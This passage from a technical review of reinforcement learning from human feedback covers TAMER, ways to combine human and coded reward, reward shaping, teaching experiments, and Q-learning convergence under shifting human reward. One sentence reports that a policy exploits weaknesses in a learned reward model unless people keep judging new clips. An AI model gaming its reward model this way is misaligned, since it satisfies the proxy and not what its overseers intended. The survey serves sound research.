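$$w \leftarrow w + \alpha f\, \nabla_w \ln \pi_w(a \mid s)$$

Here α is the step size and the gradient $\nabla_w \ln \pi_w(a \mid s)$ is the direction of parameter change that makes the action more likely. Praise moves the parameters in that direction, and blame moves them in the opposite direction.

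Human feedback is not an ordinary MDP reward, and Bahrpeyma regards recognising this as the main theoretical contribution of this research. Because of this difference, two learners can receive the same feedback signals and need different updates. Zhang and colleagues describe tests with simulated feedback in which whether an algorithm converged depended critically on whether the feedback was of the kind the algorithm was designed for. Designers have some influence over the kind of feedback teachers give, because instructions to teachers can change it.

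### Adding feedback to a coded reward

A learner can use a teacher's feedback alongside an existing reward function. Knox and Stone describe human feedback as rich but flawed, and coded reward as flawless but poor. A teacher can comment on any move but makes mistakes, gets bored and may have low standards. The coded reward may be informative only at the end, and it is flawless only in the sense that it defines the task. The formula can still be wrong, as it was for many of the experts in the study by Booth and colleagues.

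In these experiments a person first trained a TAMER learner. The researchers then kept its model $\hat{H}$ fixed while a standard algorithm, SARSA(λ), learned action values from the coded reward. They tried eight ways of giving SARSA(λ) the benefit of $\hat{H}$. Knox and Stone (2012), in *Reinforcement Learning from Simultaneous Human and MDP Reward*, named the four most successful:

| Method | Formula | What it changes |
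|---|---|---|
| Reward shaping | $R'(s,a) = R(s,a) + \beta\hat{H}(s,a)$ | The reward that the learner adds up |
| Q augmentation | $Q'(s,a) = Q(s,a) + \beta\hat{H}(s,a)$ | The action values, both for choosing and for learning |
| Action biasing | $a = \arg\max_a\,[Q(s,a) + \beta\hat{H}(s,a)]$ | Only the choice of action |
| Control sharing | $P(a = \arg\max_a \hat{H}(s,a)) = \min(\beta, 1)$ | How often the teacher's model chooses the action |

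The weight β sets the teacher's influence. It stayed constant in Q augmentation but shrank after each episode in the other three methods. In the 2010 experiments, the researchers multiplied it by 0.98 each time, which leaves about 13% of its starting value after 100 episodes.

As an example of action biasing, suppose the car estimates that accelerating left will earn −60 in total and accelerating right −58, while the teacher's model predicts +1 for left and −0.5 for right. With β = 2, the scores are −58 and −59, so the car goes left. If nothing else changed, it would switch to the right after 21 episodes, when β had fallen to 1.31. But by then the car would usually have tried going left many times, and its estimate would reflect what happened. The teacher's model therefore affects which actions the car tries early on, while its later choices eventually depend on the coded reward.

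Knox and Stone took two models from the 19 people who had trained the mountain car, the best one and one of roughly average quality, and ran each method at least 30 times for 500 episodes. Reward shaping, action biasing and control sharing all earned more total reward than SARSA(λ) alone with either of two sets of initial action values, and action biasing earned the most. Even after 1,000 episodes, SARSA(λ) alone performed worse than almost all the combinations that had beaten it after 500, so the benefit was more than a faster start.

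Performance depended heavily on the initial action values. SARSA(λ) alone did best when every value started at 0, which is optimistic in a task where each step gives a reward of −1. The combined methods almost always did better when the values started at about −120. Values that start at 0 can only fall, so the actions that the teacher's model recommends soon look worse than actions the car has never tried. The learner must then try all the bad actions to learn that they are bad. When the values start at about −120, a good action gains value when the car takes it.

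The 2012 experiments added a second task, cart pole, in which the learner moves a cart to keep a pole upright. Action biasing and control sharing beat both SARSA(λ) and the TAMER policy on both tasks, in total reward and in final performance. Q augmentation also beat both on cart pole, but by significantly less. Reward shaping made no significant difference there, even with the best β tested. The researchers concluded that methods work better when they affect the choice of action more directly and interfere less with what the learner computes from its experience. Action biasing guides exploration directly without changing the reward, whereas reward shaping guides it only indirectly, by changing the reward.

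This is good evidence against simply adding the two rewards, but it comes from two small tasks and one learning algorithm, and one of the researchers trained the model for cart pole. Yu, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Shaping Strategies in Human-in-the-loop Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, argue that the ranking may hold only if the teacher makes few errors and has enough influence. Their learner therefore keeps all four methods and uses the coded reward to estimate how well each works. It picks one at the start of each episode, favouring those with higher estimates. They report that this worked well compared with using a single method, both with simulated teachers and with real people. They could test people only on a five-by-five Pac-Man maze, where a single run already took about an hour and a half.

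A teacher may also want to step in while the learner is already learning from the coded reward. A β that shrinks on a fixed schedule is then useless, because nobody knows in advance when the teacher will start. Knox and Stone instead made β depend on how recently the teacher had trained the learner in similar situations:

$$\beta = c\,\frac{\sum_i e_i f_i}{\sum_i f_i}$$

Each feature $f_i$, from 0 to 1, measures how close the current situation is to one region of the task. Its trace $e_i$ rises towards 1 while the teacher trains the learner in that region and decays otherwise. The constant $c$ was 100 for action biasing in mountain car. With that value, a fraction of 0.9 in a region the teacher has just covered would give a β of 90, and a fraction of 0.05 far from that region would give a β of 5.

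Action biasing and control sharing both earned more reward than SARSA(λ) alone in this setting, whether teaching began at the start or after 20 to 25 episodes. Each condition had only three runs, too few for statistical significance, and the teacher was one of the researchers. In three of four comparisons, a learner with earlier experience of the coded reward did better than one taught from the start, and in the fourth they did about equally well.

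### Which additions leave the best policy unchanged

A mistaken teacher can make a bad policy the best one if the learner adds the feedback to its reward. Potential-based shaping, which rewards each move by the change in the potential $\Phi$, avoids this. The reason is clear from the discounted sum of these additions along any route:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\left[\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\right] = -\Phi(s_0)$$

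Each state's potential is added when the learner arrives and subtracted when it leaves, so the two cancel. If the potential is 0 where an episode ends, only the starting state's potential remains, and it is subtracted. The new action values are therefore $Q'(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \Phi(s)$. The values of all actions in a state fall by the same amount, so the best action doesn't change.

If the potential is minus the number of moves left, the action values in the cell ten moves from the goal change from −9 and −10 to 1 and 0. They still differ by 1, but the reward for the step itself is now 0 for the correct move and −1 for moving into the wall, so the learner can tell the two moves apart at once.

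Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved this result and a form of its converse in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. Any other change to the reward, except multiplying all of it by a positive constant and adding a constant, can make a worse policy the best one in some tasks. At γ = 1, the additions must sum to zero around every cycle (Brown University lecture slides, 2024). The potential may change during training, as long as the learner, when leaving a state, subtracts the same value it used on arriving. The course notes *Reward Shaping* credit this extension to Devlin and Kudenko.

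Raw human reward doesn't have this form. A teacher who praises a step forward and stays silent when the robot steps back has added +1 around a cycle, where the rule requires 0. The guarantee also fails without cycles. The teacher who overlooks the gap in the wall, for example, prefers the 25-step route to the 19-step one. Say the two routes share their first ten moves, and this teacher praises every move of the long route, punishes the turn towards the gap and gives no feedback after it. With γ = 1 and β = 1, the long route earns −24 + 25 = 1 and the 19-step route earns −18 + 10 − 1 = −9, so the added feedback has made the longer route the better one.

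Shrinking the weight β eventually solves this problem. The long route is ahead by $16\beta - 6$, so it loses its lead once β falls below 0.375, which takes 49 episodes if β is multiplied by 0.98 after each one. The learner must then revise the values it learned from the distorted reward. Action biasing and control sharing never alter the reward, so as β shrinks, the learner is left with action values learned from the coded reward alone.

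Q augmentation can keep β constant for a different reason. Wiewiora (2011) proved that a learner with potential-based shaping makes the same updates as a learner without shaping whose action values start at the potential. Q augmentation has a similar effect in a learner that stores a separate value for each state and action. The combined values start out higher by $\beta\hat{H}$, and the learner then corrects them from experience with the coded reward, so it can overrule the teacher.

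In 2010, Knox and Stone turned the teacher's feedback into a potential, which keeps the guarantee. They used the highest prediction in each state, $\Phi(s) = \max_a \hat{H}(s,a)$, as the potential. Of the eight methods, this one had the least effect. A potential can only rank states, and they suggest that human feedback mostly ranks the actions within a state. If a teacher gives one press of praise for the right move anywhere in the grid, the potential is the same next to the goal as nineteen moves away. Knox and Stone add that their teachers may have adapted to TAMER, which does not use information about which states are better.

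## What a human teacher achieves, and at what price

In experiments, the clearest benefit of a human teacher is a fast start. Knox and Stone tested this on Tetris, in which a player stacks falling pieces and clears a line by filling it. A coded reward is easy to write here, at one point per cleared line. The researchers hid it from their TAMER learners and had nine people teach with two keys instead. After two practice runs, each person taught a fresh learner, and by the third game these learners cleared about 66 lines per game. Learners that other groups had trained on a coded reward had hardly begun by then, but most of them ended far ahead:

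| Learner | Lines per game at game 3 | Lines per game at its best | Games needed for its best |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAMER, with a human teacher | 66 | 66 | 3 |
| RRL-KBR | 5 | 50 | 120 |
| Policy iteration | about 0 | 3,183 | 1,500 |
| Cross-entropy method | about 0 | 348,895 | 5,000 |
| Genetic algorithm | about 0 | 586,103 | 3,000 |

Most of the teachers stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game because they didn't think they could improve the learner further. The genetic algorithm eventually cleared almost 9,000 times as many lines as the learner did.

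In mountain car, 19 people each taught three learners for up to 20 episodes. The researchers compared each person's second and third learners with two versions of SARSA(λ), one tuned to do well over three episodes and the other over 20. On average, the taught learners beat the three-episode version throughout. They beat the 20-episode version for the first five episodes and then did about as well as it did. The learners of the five worst teachers did somewhat worse than the 20-episode version. The four teachers with no background in computer science did at least as well as the other 15.

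These experiments are evidence only about speed. Both tasks already had a coded reward, which the researchers used to score the results, so the teachers didn't save anyone the work of writing one. The teachers helped because they knew from the start what good play looks like.

### Fifteen minutes of bowling

*Deep TAMER* (Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues, 2017) moved to a task where the learner sees only the screen, the Atari game Bowling. The player positions a figure, releases the ball and can make it spin once on its way to the pins. The game ran at about 20 frames per second. Nine people practised teaching for 10 minutes and then taught a fresh learner for 15, giving roughly 1,000 signals each. The program stored every signal and learned from it repeatedly, so it could update its model of the teacher more often than the teacher pressed a key.

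On average, the learners passed their teachers' scores after 7 minutes and an expert player's score after 15. Six of the nine ended up playing better than their teachers. Two standard deep reinforcement learning methods of the time, trained on the game's score, learned nothing useful in 15 minutes. Even after 50 to 100 million steps, such methods had not found a successful strategy, and several published learners scored between 35 and 70 out of 270.

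The comparison favours the human teachers in some ways. Bowling was known to be hard for those methods, probably because points are rare. Each teacher's own score came from just two games. The learner also had a head start, because before any teaching the researchers had trained part of its network to compress each pair of screen images into 100 numbers, using images from random play. Five other people taught the original TAMER, which had a simpler model, and their learners made no progress in the same 15 minutes, so the teachers' knowledge was useful only to a learner that engineers had prepared well.

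### An hour of comparisons for a backflip

Training on Bowling took 15 minutes because the learner needed only about 18,000 steps. Many tasks take hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, too much for people to watch in full. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*, people therefore judged less than 1% of what the learner did, and a reward model supplied the reward for the rest.

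The program showed a person two clips of the learner, each one to two seconds long. The person picked the better one, called them equal or said that they could not be compared. The reward model $\hat r$ gives a number to every step, and the researchers fitted it on the assumption that a person prefers clip 1 to clip 2 with probability

$$\hat P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{\hat R_1}}{e^{\hat R_1} + e^{\hat R_2}}$$

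where $\hat R_1$ and $\hat R_2$ are the sums of $\hat r$ over each clip. If the sums are 2 and 1, the model predicts that the person will choose clip 1 in 73% of cases. If the person chooses clip 2, fitting moves the two sums closer together or reverses their order. Meanwhile an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm trains the policy on $\hat r$, and the new behaviour provides new clips.

A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about an hour of such feedback. On the standard test tasks, contractors took three to five seconds to compare each pair, or 720 to 1,200 comparisons an hour, and each task required between 30 minutes and five hours of human time. These tasks already had coded rewards, and the aim was to do nearly as well without them. Human feedback worked better than the coded rewards on some of the tasks, which the researchers attributed to people rewarding useful progress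 that the coded rewards didn't count.

They were too pessimistic in thinking it "unclear how to hand-engineer a reward function" for the backflip. *Learning from Observations Using a Single Video Demonstration and Human Feedback* (2019) used a hand-coded backflip reward, and the learner trained on it did one more flip than a learner trained on preferences. But the preference method had only 350 human annotations, which is less than half an hour of work at the contractors' speed. The result shows that a backflip reward can be written by hand, but not whether it beats a full hour of teaching.

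### When only the user knows what is good

A programmer can at least try to define a backflip in code. In other tasks, the right behaviour depends on what a particular person wants. For example, Isbell and colleagues' agent Cobot learned from the users of a text-based online world and, as Knox and Stone report, acted there on its own initiative. Code can record everything people type there, but a programmer has no formula for whether a remark was welcome, and a remark that pleases one user may annoy another.

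Pilarski and colleagues (2011) had a person train the controller of a myoelectric prosthesis, an artificial limb that responds to electrical signals from the user's muscles. The correct movement is the one the user intended. Sensors can measure the muscle signals and the limb's position, but only the user knows the intention, and can immediately judge whether the movement matched it. According to *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*, the drawback is that the controller learned only during episodes in which the person was giving feedback. This is tolerable for a device that somebody uses every day, because the teacher is always there, but it would be impractical for an Atari game that takes thousands of hours to learn.

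### Keeping the teacher's attention

A teacher who loses interest gives less feedback, and what the screen shows affects how long they keep teaching. Li, Hung and colleagues, in *Using Informative Behavior to Increase Engagement in the TAMER Framework*, let people teach a learner to play Tetris over the internet as often as they liked for seven days. They recruited 70 people but could use data from only 51, because the others either never started or logged in with the wrong identity. Some teachers saw only the game. Others also saw a graph of either the lines cleared in each game or the learner's uncertainty about its moves.

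| Graph on the screen | Teaching time | Amount of feedback | Final lines per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 927 |
| Lines cleared | 3.2 times as long | 2.7 times as much | 1,242 |
| Learner's uncertainty | 2.3 times as long | 4.9 times as much | 645 |

The teachers who gave the most feedback produced the worst players. The uncertainty bar went down whenever they rated a move in an unfamiliar position, and Li and colleagues suspect that people tried to lower the bar instead of improving the play. The differences in final lines were not statistically significant, so this explanation is tentative, but the number of key presses is still a poor measure of a teacher's contribution.

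All three groups far exceeded the 66 lines cleared in the earlier Tetris study. The teachers had much more time, but engineers had also given the learners a more detailed description of the board. Comparing the two studies does not show how much each difference contributed.

### Ratings, recommendations and corrections

Ratings carry less information than instructions, and the gap grows with the number of actions. If a learner has eight possible actions, a person who names the best one provides three bits ($\log_2 8 = 3$), while one who marks an action as right or wrong provides at most one.

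Bignold, Cruz and colleagues (2020), in *Human Engagement Providing Evaluative and Informative Advice for Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, compared how people use these two kinds of advice. Twenty students with no machine learning experience each advised a mountain car learner for one episode. Ten rated the car's last action (evaluative advice) and ten recommended left or right for its next one (informative advice). They had half a second per step to press a key. The best strategy is to accelerate in the direction the car is already moving, so the researchers could check every press against it.

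The recommendations were correct almost twice as often as the ratings, a difference far too large to be chance. The students who gave recommendations also advised on more than twice as many steps, and on nearly twice the share of all steps. The evidence for the difference in share is weaker, because its p-value is 0.11 and researchers usually require less than 0.05. Bignold and colleagues called this difference significant because they had set their threshold at 0.1146, which is exactly the p-value of another comparison in the study.

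Timing probably explains much of the gap in accuracy. If the student presses a key one step late, a recommendation to go left is usually still correct, because the best action rarely changes from one step to the next. But a late "wrong" is applied to the next action, which may have been right, because an untrained car acts almost at random. TAMER deals with this delay by spreading credit over recent steps, whereas this learner applied each rating to a single step. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that delay makes ratings unreliable in a fast task than that people judge badly. The students also knew which action to recommend because the researchers had explained the best strategy beforehand. A teacher without that knowledge might still rate the outcome correctly.

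Some recent methods ask for a hint about the direction of improvement, such as "more to the left". Schiavi, Cramariuc and colleagues (2025), in *CueLearner*, train a network $\phi$ to predict these hints. When the learner proposes an action $a_0$, the network corrects it repeatedly,

$$a_{k+1} = a_k + \phi(s, a_k)$$

until the corrections become very small or reach a set number. The learner still uses a simple coded reward, and the hints only guide what it tries. With 350 to 500 hints, a simulated four-legged robot learned to walk to a goal without collisions. Ratings needed almost ten times as many labels for the same result, and in a billiards task five times as many. Demonstrations were cheaper still on the walking task, at 50 to 100 labels. However, computer programs played the teacher in these comparisons, and they could compute the direction of improvement exactly. The researchers also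 trained a policy with hints from a real person and ran it on a real robot, which shows that the method is feasible but doesn't confirm the savings.

A person can also take over the controls when a robot goes wrong. *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) studied eight people who supervised a simulated robot arm this way. Their corrections were worse than the actions of a fully trained policy, and often followed a different plan from the one the robot finally learned, such as gripping an object from the other side. Copying them closely would therefore hold the robot back. *Q-OIL* instead gave the learner a small bonus for each step on which a person was in control, so that it would explore similar actions.

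If the learner counted this bonus when forecasting future reward, it would learn to value the mistakes that make a person step in. The program therefore keeps two sets of action values. One includes the bonus and guides the policy, while the other includes only the task's reward and is used to forecast reward from later steps.

Four people tested this method and five others on simulated robots, and one person tested it on a real arm. On the real arm, its success rates were 10 to 50% higher than those of other methods that learn from interventions, with almost 30% less human effort. On a two-armed robot that had to put a bottle into the side pocket of a backpack, it succeeded in 15 of 30 attempts, while the best alternative succeeded in none. Few people took part, but these results come from real teachers, unlike the billiards and walking results. The results also depended on a coded reward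 for completing the task, so the human teacher made learning faster but did not replace the reward function.

### Asking less often

Teachers get tired of questions. Bignold and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people whom a learner had bombarded with questions said they would "turn their brain off" or lose track of what they were teaching. An obvious remedy is for the learner to ask only when the answer is likely to help.

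*Selective Progress-Aware Querying for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Muraleedharan and J H, 2025) tests a rule called SPARQ on a simulated arm that has to pick up a cube. Under this rule, the learner asks for help when its results get worse or have not improved for a set number of steps. It must wait after each question and stay within a fixed budget. "Always" means the learner asked at every opportunity.

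| When the learner asked | Share of the budget used | Final success |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0% | 61% |
| Always | 26.6% | 100% |
| When progress stalled (SPARQ) | 13.2% | 100% |
| At random | 12.6% | 100% |

SPARQ and asking at random both halved the number of questions. Muraleedharan and J H explain that the task was so simple that help was useful at almost any moment. They expect their rule to do better on harder tasks, but did not test this. A program answered the questions instead of a person.

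The backflip researchers got similar results with a different rule. They trained several reward models and asked people about the clips on which the models' predictions differed most. In some tasks this performed worse than choosing clips at random. Asking fewer questions clearly saves effort, but there is little evidence here that choosing carefully when to ask saves much more.

### Is human reward easier to implement?

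Knox and Stone call TAMER "easy-to-implement", and the instructions published with their paper (Knox and Stone, 2009) support the claim well. An engineer with a working SARSA(λ) program needs to make six small changes, such as setting γ to 0 and replacing the coded reward with the teacher's feedback.

This takes a few minutes, but the recipe starts from a program that "already learns effectively in the target domain". Somebody has to build that program first, and engineers normally tune one by running it repeatedly on a coded reward. Knox and Stone tuned their SARSA(λ) learners for mountain car over fifty or more rounds, trying several values in each. If a person taught the program instead, fifty rounds would take more than 12 hours, even at just 15 minutes per round.

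Using the interface also takes effort. The same instructions warn teachers that the learner receives no feedback unless the right window is on top, and that a remote connection could add a delay that spoils the results. Before teaching mountain car, people had to drive the car themselves until they knew a good strategy. Much of this effort carries over to the next task, though, because teachers can use the same two keys to give feedback in both mountain car and Tetris.

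A fair comparison therefore has to count the hours of both the engineer and the teacher. Let $E$ be the hours it takes to write a coded reward and install whatever measures it, $I$ the hours for a feedback interface, and $T$ the teacher's hours per training run. For $n$ runs, the human teacher takes fewer hours in total if

$$I + nT < E$$

Suppose an engineer would need 40 hours for the reward and its sensors, but 8 for the teaching interface. If each run needs 10 minutes of practice and 15 of teaching, using a human teacher saves time for up to 76 runs. The engineer's hours are invented, but real cases are far enough from the break-even point that the answer is obvious. A prosthesis needs one good controller for one person, and no amount of engineering time would produce a formula for what that person intends, so a human teacher is the better choice. For Tetris, $E$ is a few minutes, and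 the only reason to use a teacher is the fast start. In a laboratory that trains thousands of learners to compare algorithms, the teacher's hours would add up, and a coded reward takes far less human time.

A reward model lowers $T$, because one set of answers can be used for a very long training run. However, the backflip paper reports that people had to keep judging new clips during training, rather than only at the start, or the policy would exploit weaknesses in the reward model.

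Teaching also requires less technical skill than designing a reward function. The contractors in that study had only a one- or two-sentence description of each task, and at least a quarter of the people who taught Tetris and mountain car could not program. An organisation with many willing users and few engineers may therefore prefer human teaching even when it takes more hours in total.

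## What convergence proofs assume about the reward

Experiments with a few minutes or hours of teaching cannot show whether a learner would settle if the teaching went on, or what it would settle on. For some algorithms with a coded reward, proofs establish both. The best-known proof concerns Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989.

### The Q-learning theorem

Q-learning keeps a separate estimate $Q(s,a)$ for every state and action. After each step it moves one of these estimates part of the way towards a new target:

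$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\right]$$

Here $r$ is the reward the learner has just received, $s'$ is the state it has reached, and α is the step size, between 0 and 1. If the old estimate is 2, the target is 3 and α is 0.1, the new estimate is 2.1. The target includes the learner's estimate of the future reward it can get from $s'$, so early targets are often badly wrong.

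Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, proved that the estimates nevertheless converge, with probability 1, to the action values of the best policy. A learner that always takes the action with the highest estimate then ends up following a best policy. The theorem needs several conditions:

| Condition | What can happen without it |
|---|---|
| Finitely many states and actions, each pair with its own estimate | Updating one pair disturbs the estimates of others |
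| The learner tries every pair again and again without end | An untried action keeps its starting estimate |
| The step sizes for each pair add up to infinity | The estimate stops short of the right value |
| The squares of those step sizes have a finite sum | Random variation in the reward keeps moving the estimate |
| The reward has bounded variance | Rare, huge rewards may never average out |
| The mean reward depends only on the state and action | There may be no single right value to approach |

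The step size 1/n, where n counts the updates of that pair, meets both conditions on step sizes. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, while the squares of its terms add up to about 1.64. Steps of 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on shrink too fast, so the estimate would keep half of its starting value however many rewards arrived.

Watkins and Dayan assumed that rewards stay within fixed limits. *On the Convergence of Stochastic Iterative Dynamic Programming Algorithms* (Jaakkola, Jordan and Singh, 1993) and *Asynchronous Stochastic Approximation and Q-Learning* (Tsitsiklis, 1994) require only that the variance of the rewards be bounded. A teacher with two keys satisfies both conditions, because there is a limit to how fast anyone can press a key. Human teachers break the condition on the mean reward instead.

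The discussion so far applies when γ is below 1. At γ = 1, Tsitsiklis also requires any policy that may never reach the goal to have an infinite expected cost from at least one starting state. The −1-per-move reward meets this requirement, but feedback from a teacher who praises most moves does not.

*Towards Formalizing Reinforcement Learning Theory* (Zhang, 2025) checks a version of the theorem in Lean, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the ones before. This check is useful because published convergence proofs in this field have contained serious errors. Zhang's version explicitly assumes that the reward is a fixed function $r(s,a)$ with no random variation.

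### Where the proof uses the reward

Jaakkola and colleagues split each target into its average and a random remainder. The average is the mean reward $R(s,a)$ plus γ times the expected value of the next state, as in the equation for the best policy's action values. The correct values, $Q^*$, satisfy that equation exactly, so subtracting $Q^*(s,a)$ from the average target cancels the mean reward and leaves only γ times the expected error in the next state's value. With γ = 0.9, if no estimate is off by more than 10, no average target is off by more than 9. Once the estimates have moved to within 9 of the correct values, the average targets are within 8.1, and so on towards zero.

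The cancellation works only if the mean reward stays the same. If a teacher's average rating for a move is 0.5 higher today than the average that defines $Q^*$, today's targets for that move are 0.5 too high on average, even when every other estimate is perfect.

The proof uses the bounded variance and the shrinking steps to show that the random remainder averages out. Tsitsiklis requires the remainder to have a mean of zero given everything that has happened so far. A teacher who misses presses at random meets this condition, but one who becomes stricter after a run of mistakes does not, because the average rating then depends on the recent past.

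Watkins and Dayan's proof uses an imaginary card game. Each card records one step of real experience: the state, the action, the reward, the next state and the step size α. To take an action, the player searches down from the newest card for one with the same state and action, then flips a coin that lands heads with probability α. On heads, the player collects the reward on the card, moves to its next state and continues with only the older cards. On tails, the player keeps searching. A player who reaches the bottom gets the starting estimate.

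Q-learning's current estimates are exactly the highest total rewards a player can expect in this game. As the deck grows, the game comes to resemble the real task, because the rewards on the cards are unbiased samples of the real ones. If the teacher switched from praise to blame halfway through, the deck contains cards from both periods, and the game doesn't resemble the task as it was in either one.

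### Noise alone only delays learning

A learner can fail by never settling, or by settling on a policy the teacher did not want. Random variation around a fixed mean causes neither failure. Suppose a teacher approves the correct turn at a junction 60% of the time and the wrong turn 40% of the time, at random. If approval counts as +1 and disapproval as −1, the mean rating is +0.2 for the correct turn and −0.2 for the wrong one. A myopic learner with step size 1/n averages the ratings of each turn. After 25 ratings of each, it ranks the wrong turn higher about 6% of the time. After 100 of each, this falls to about 0.15%, and it approaches zero as ratings accumulate.

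A perfectly consistent teacher would have needed to rate each turn only once, so the noise makes teaching take longer. *Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-learning with Near-Optimal Rates* (Maity and Mitra, 2025) cites results that Q-learning's error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$ after $T$ steps, so halving the error takes four times as many steps. This matters more when a person supplies the reward. The grid has 120 state-action pairs, and rating each one 100 times would take over three hours at one rating per second.

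### A teacher who changes standards

Now suppose that a teacher approves an action 100 times and then, having raised their standards, disapproves of it every time. A myopic learner with step size 1/t, where t counts the judgements, still averages all of them equally. After judgement t its estimate is

$$\frac{100 - (t - 100)}{t} = \frac{200 - t}{t}$$

which stays positive until judgement 200. A learner with a constant step of 0.1 forgets old ratings much faster. After k disapprovals its estimate is about $2 \times 0.9^k - 1$, which is negative from the seventh onwards.

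| Disapprovals so far | Estimate with step 1/t | Estimate with step 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 7 | 0.87 | −0.04 |
| 100 | 0.00 | −1.00 |
| 900 | −0.80 | −1.00 |

The constant step looks better here only because this teacher is perfectly consistent before and after the change. With the 60% teacher at the junction, each estimate would keep fluctuating around its mean with a standard deviation of about 0.22. The learner would rank the wrong turn above the correct one about a tenth of the time, however long the teaching lasted. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* explains that the conditions on step sizes balance tracking against suppressing noise. A designer who expects the teacher to change has to accept either slower tracking or noisier estimates.

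A single change of standards only delays a learner with shrinking steps. From judgement 101 onwards the mean is fixed again, and the theorem holds for any starting estimates. Repeated changes can cause either kind of failure:

- If the teacher switches between approval and disapproval after every 100 judgements, the average tends to 0. The learner settles, but on a value that never matches what the teacher thinks.
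- If each period lasts twice as long as the one before, the average ends up swinging between about +1/3 and −1/3 forever. The estimate never settles, even though the steps shrink.

### Guarantees for rewards that keep changing

Theorists have mostly relaxed the conditions on the reward one at a time, but an ordinary teacher violates several at once. When the reward keeps changing, there is no fixed $Q^*$ to reach, so theorists instead bound the learner's regret, which is the extra reward that some comparison policy would have collected. *Large Scale Markov Decision Processes with Changing Rewards* (2019) uses the best single policy in hindsight as the comparison and allows the rewards to change arbitrarily within fixed limits, but it requires known transition probabilities.

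Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Adversarial Markov Decision Processes with Bandit Feedback and Unknown Transition*, removed that requirement. Their learner sees only the rewards for actions it takes, as a taught robot does. Over $T$ episodes of $L$ steps, with $|X|$ states and $|A|$ actions, its regret is at most about

$$L\,|X|\sqrt{|A|\,T}$$

apart from constant and logarithmic factors. Since $\sqrt{T}$ grows more slowly than $T$, the average loss per episode shrinks towards zero. But with the grid's 30 states and 4 actions, and rewards between 0 and 1, the bound is smaller than the largest possible loss only after 3,600 episodes. Even if every run were perfect and took 15 seconds, the teacher would have to watch for 15 hours before the guarantee meant anything.

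Comparing the learner with a fixed policy is also a weak test of how well it learns from a teacher. If the teacher wants the robot to turn left for the first half of the session and right for the second, any fixed policy is wrong half the time, so a learner can match it without adapting. The comparison also scores the fixed policy on the ratings the teacher gave the learner, but the teacher might have given different ratings after watching the fixed policy.

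A stricter measure, dynamic regret, compares the learner with the best policy for each episode. A learner can keep it low only if the total change in the rewards, which *Efficient Restarts in Non-Stationary Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls the variation budget, is not too large. In *Model-Free Non-Stationary RL*, Mao, Zhang and colleagues (2020) designed a form of Q-learning that restarts from time to time, and proved that its dynamic regret over $T$ steps grows no faster than $\Delta^{1/3}T^{2/3}$, where $\Delta$ is the variation budget. If the teacher eventually stops changing, $\Delta$ stays fixed and the regret per step shrinks to zero. If the teacher changes at a steady rate, $\Delta$ grows in proportion to $T$, so the bound does too and no longer guarantees anything. Mao and colleagues also proved that no algorithm can do much better.

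Late ratings make the bounds worse, but not disastrously. In the simplest case analyzed in *Learning Adversarial Markov Decision Processes with Delayed Feedback* (2020), the bound on regret over $K$ episodes grows with $\sqrt{K + D}$, where $D$ is the sum of all the delays. If every episode's feedback arrived three episodes late, the bound would double. This result assumes that each late reward can be matched to its episode, whereas TAMER has to estimate which action a key press refers to.

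A teacher who changes their mind changes the reward but not the environment's transitions, which avoids a harder problem. According to *Online Learning in MDPs with Partially Adversarial Transitions and Losses* (2026), if the transitions can also change arbitrarily, no efficient algorithm can bring the average regret down to zero.

### Guarantees for rewards that depend on history

Q-learning can converge even when the reward is not Markovian. Kara and Yüksel (2023), in *Q-Learning for Stochastic Control under General Information Structures and Non-Markovian Environments*, proved this for a learner with step sizes like 1/n. For each state and action, the running average of the rewards and the frequencies of the next states must both converge. The teacher who switches every 100 judgements meets the condition on rewards, but the one whose periods keep doubling does not. If both conditions hold,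 the learner's estimates converge to the optimal action values of a substitute MDP built from those long-run averages. This does not establish that the substitute's optimal policy performs well in the real task.

They illustrate this with a machine that sometimes breaks down. Faults come in clusters, and repairs fail while a fault lasts. A learner that sees only whether the machine is working learns to repair it whenever it is broken, at a long-run discounted cost of about 1.66. A learner that also remembers the previous state waits one step before repairing, when the fault is more likely to have passed, and its cost is about 1.59. Both learners converge, but the one with less memory converges to a worse policy.

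The same thing can happen with the teacher who praises the robot only the first time it enters a cell. Suppose the teacher starts afresh each episode. If the robot wanders and makes the same move into a cell four times per episode, the average reward for that move is 0.25. If the robot goes straight to the goal and makes the move once, the average is 1. The long-run average therefore depends on how the robot behaved while it was learning, and may be wrong for the policy it adopts afterwards.

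*On Q-learning Convergence for Non-Markov Decision Processes*, by Majeed and Hutter, shows that Q-learning finds the true best action values exactly when those values depend only on the current state, even if the rewards and transitions depend on more. The result assumes that rewards are bounded and that the learner can always get back to every state. In the paper's example, one visible state has two hidden versions. With γ = 0.9, one version gives a reward of about 0.24 and leads to a better state half the time, while the other gives no reward but always leads to the better state. The difference in immediate reward exactly offsets the difference in future reward, so the learner doesn't need to distinguish the two versions.

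To meet Majeed and Hutter's condition, a teacher who praises a move less because of what came before would have to make up for it later by exactly the right amount, and nothing ensures that this happens. The result does not help with a myopic learner, whose action values are mean rewards, because the condition then reduces to the earlier one on the mean reward.

Most of these results also assume a separate estimate for each pair, whereas TAMER used weighted features for mountain car. *Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation for Non-Markov Processes* (2026) extends the theory to such features, again provided long-run averages settle, but notes that learning the best action values with them is harder to analyse.

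### Guarantees for corrupted rewards

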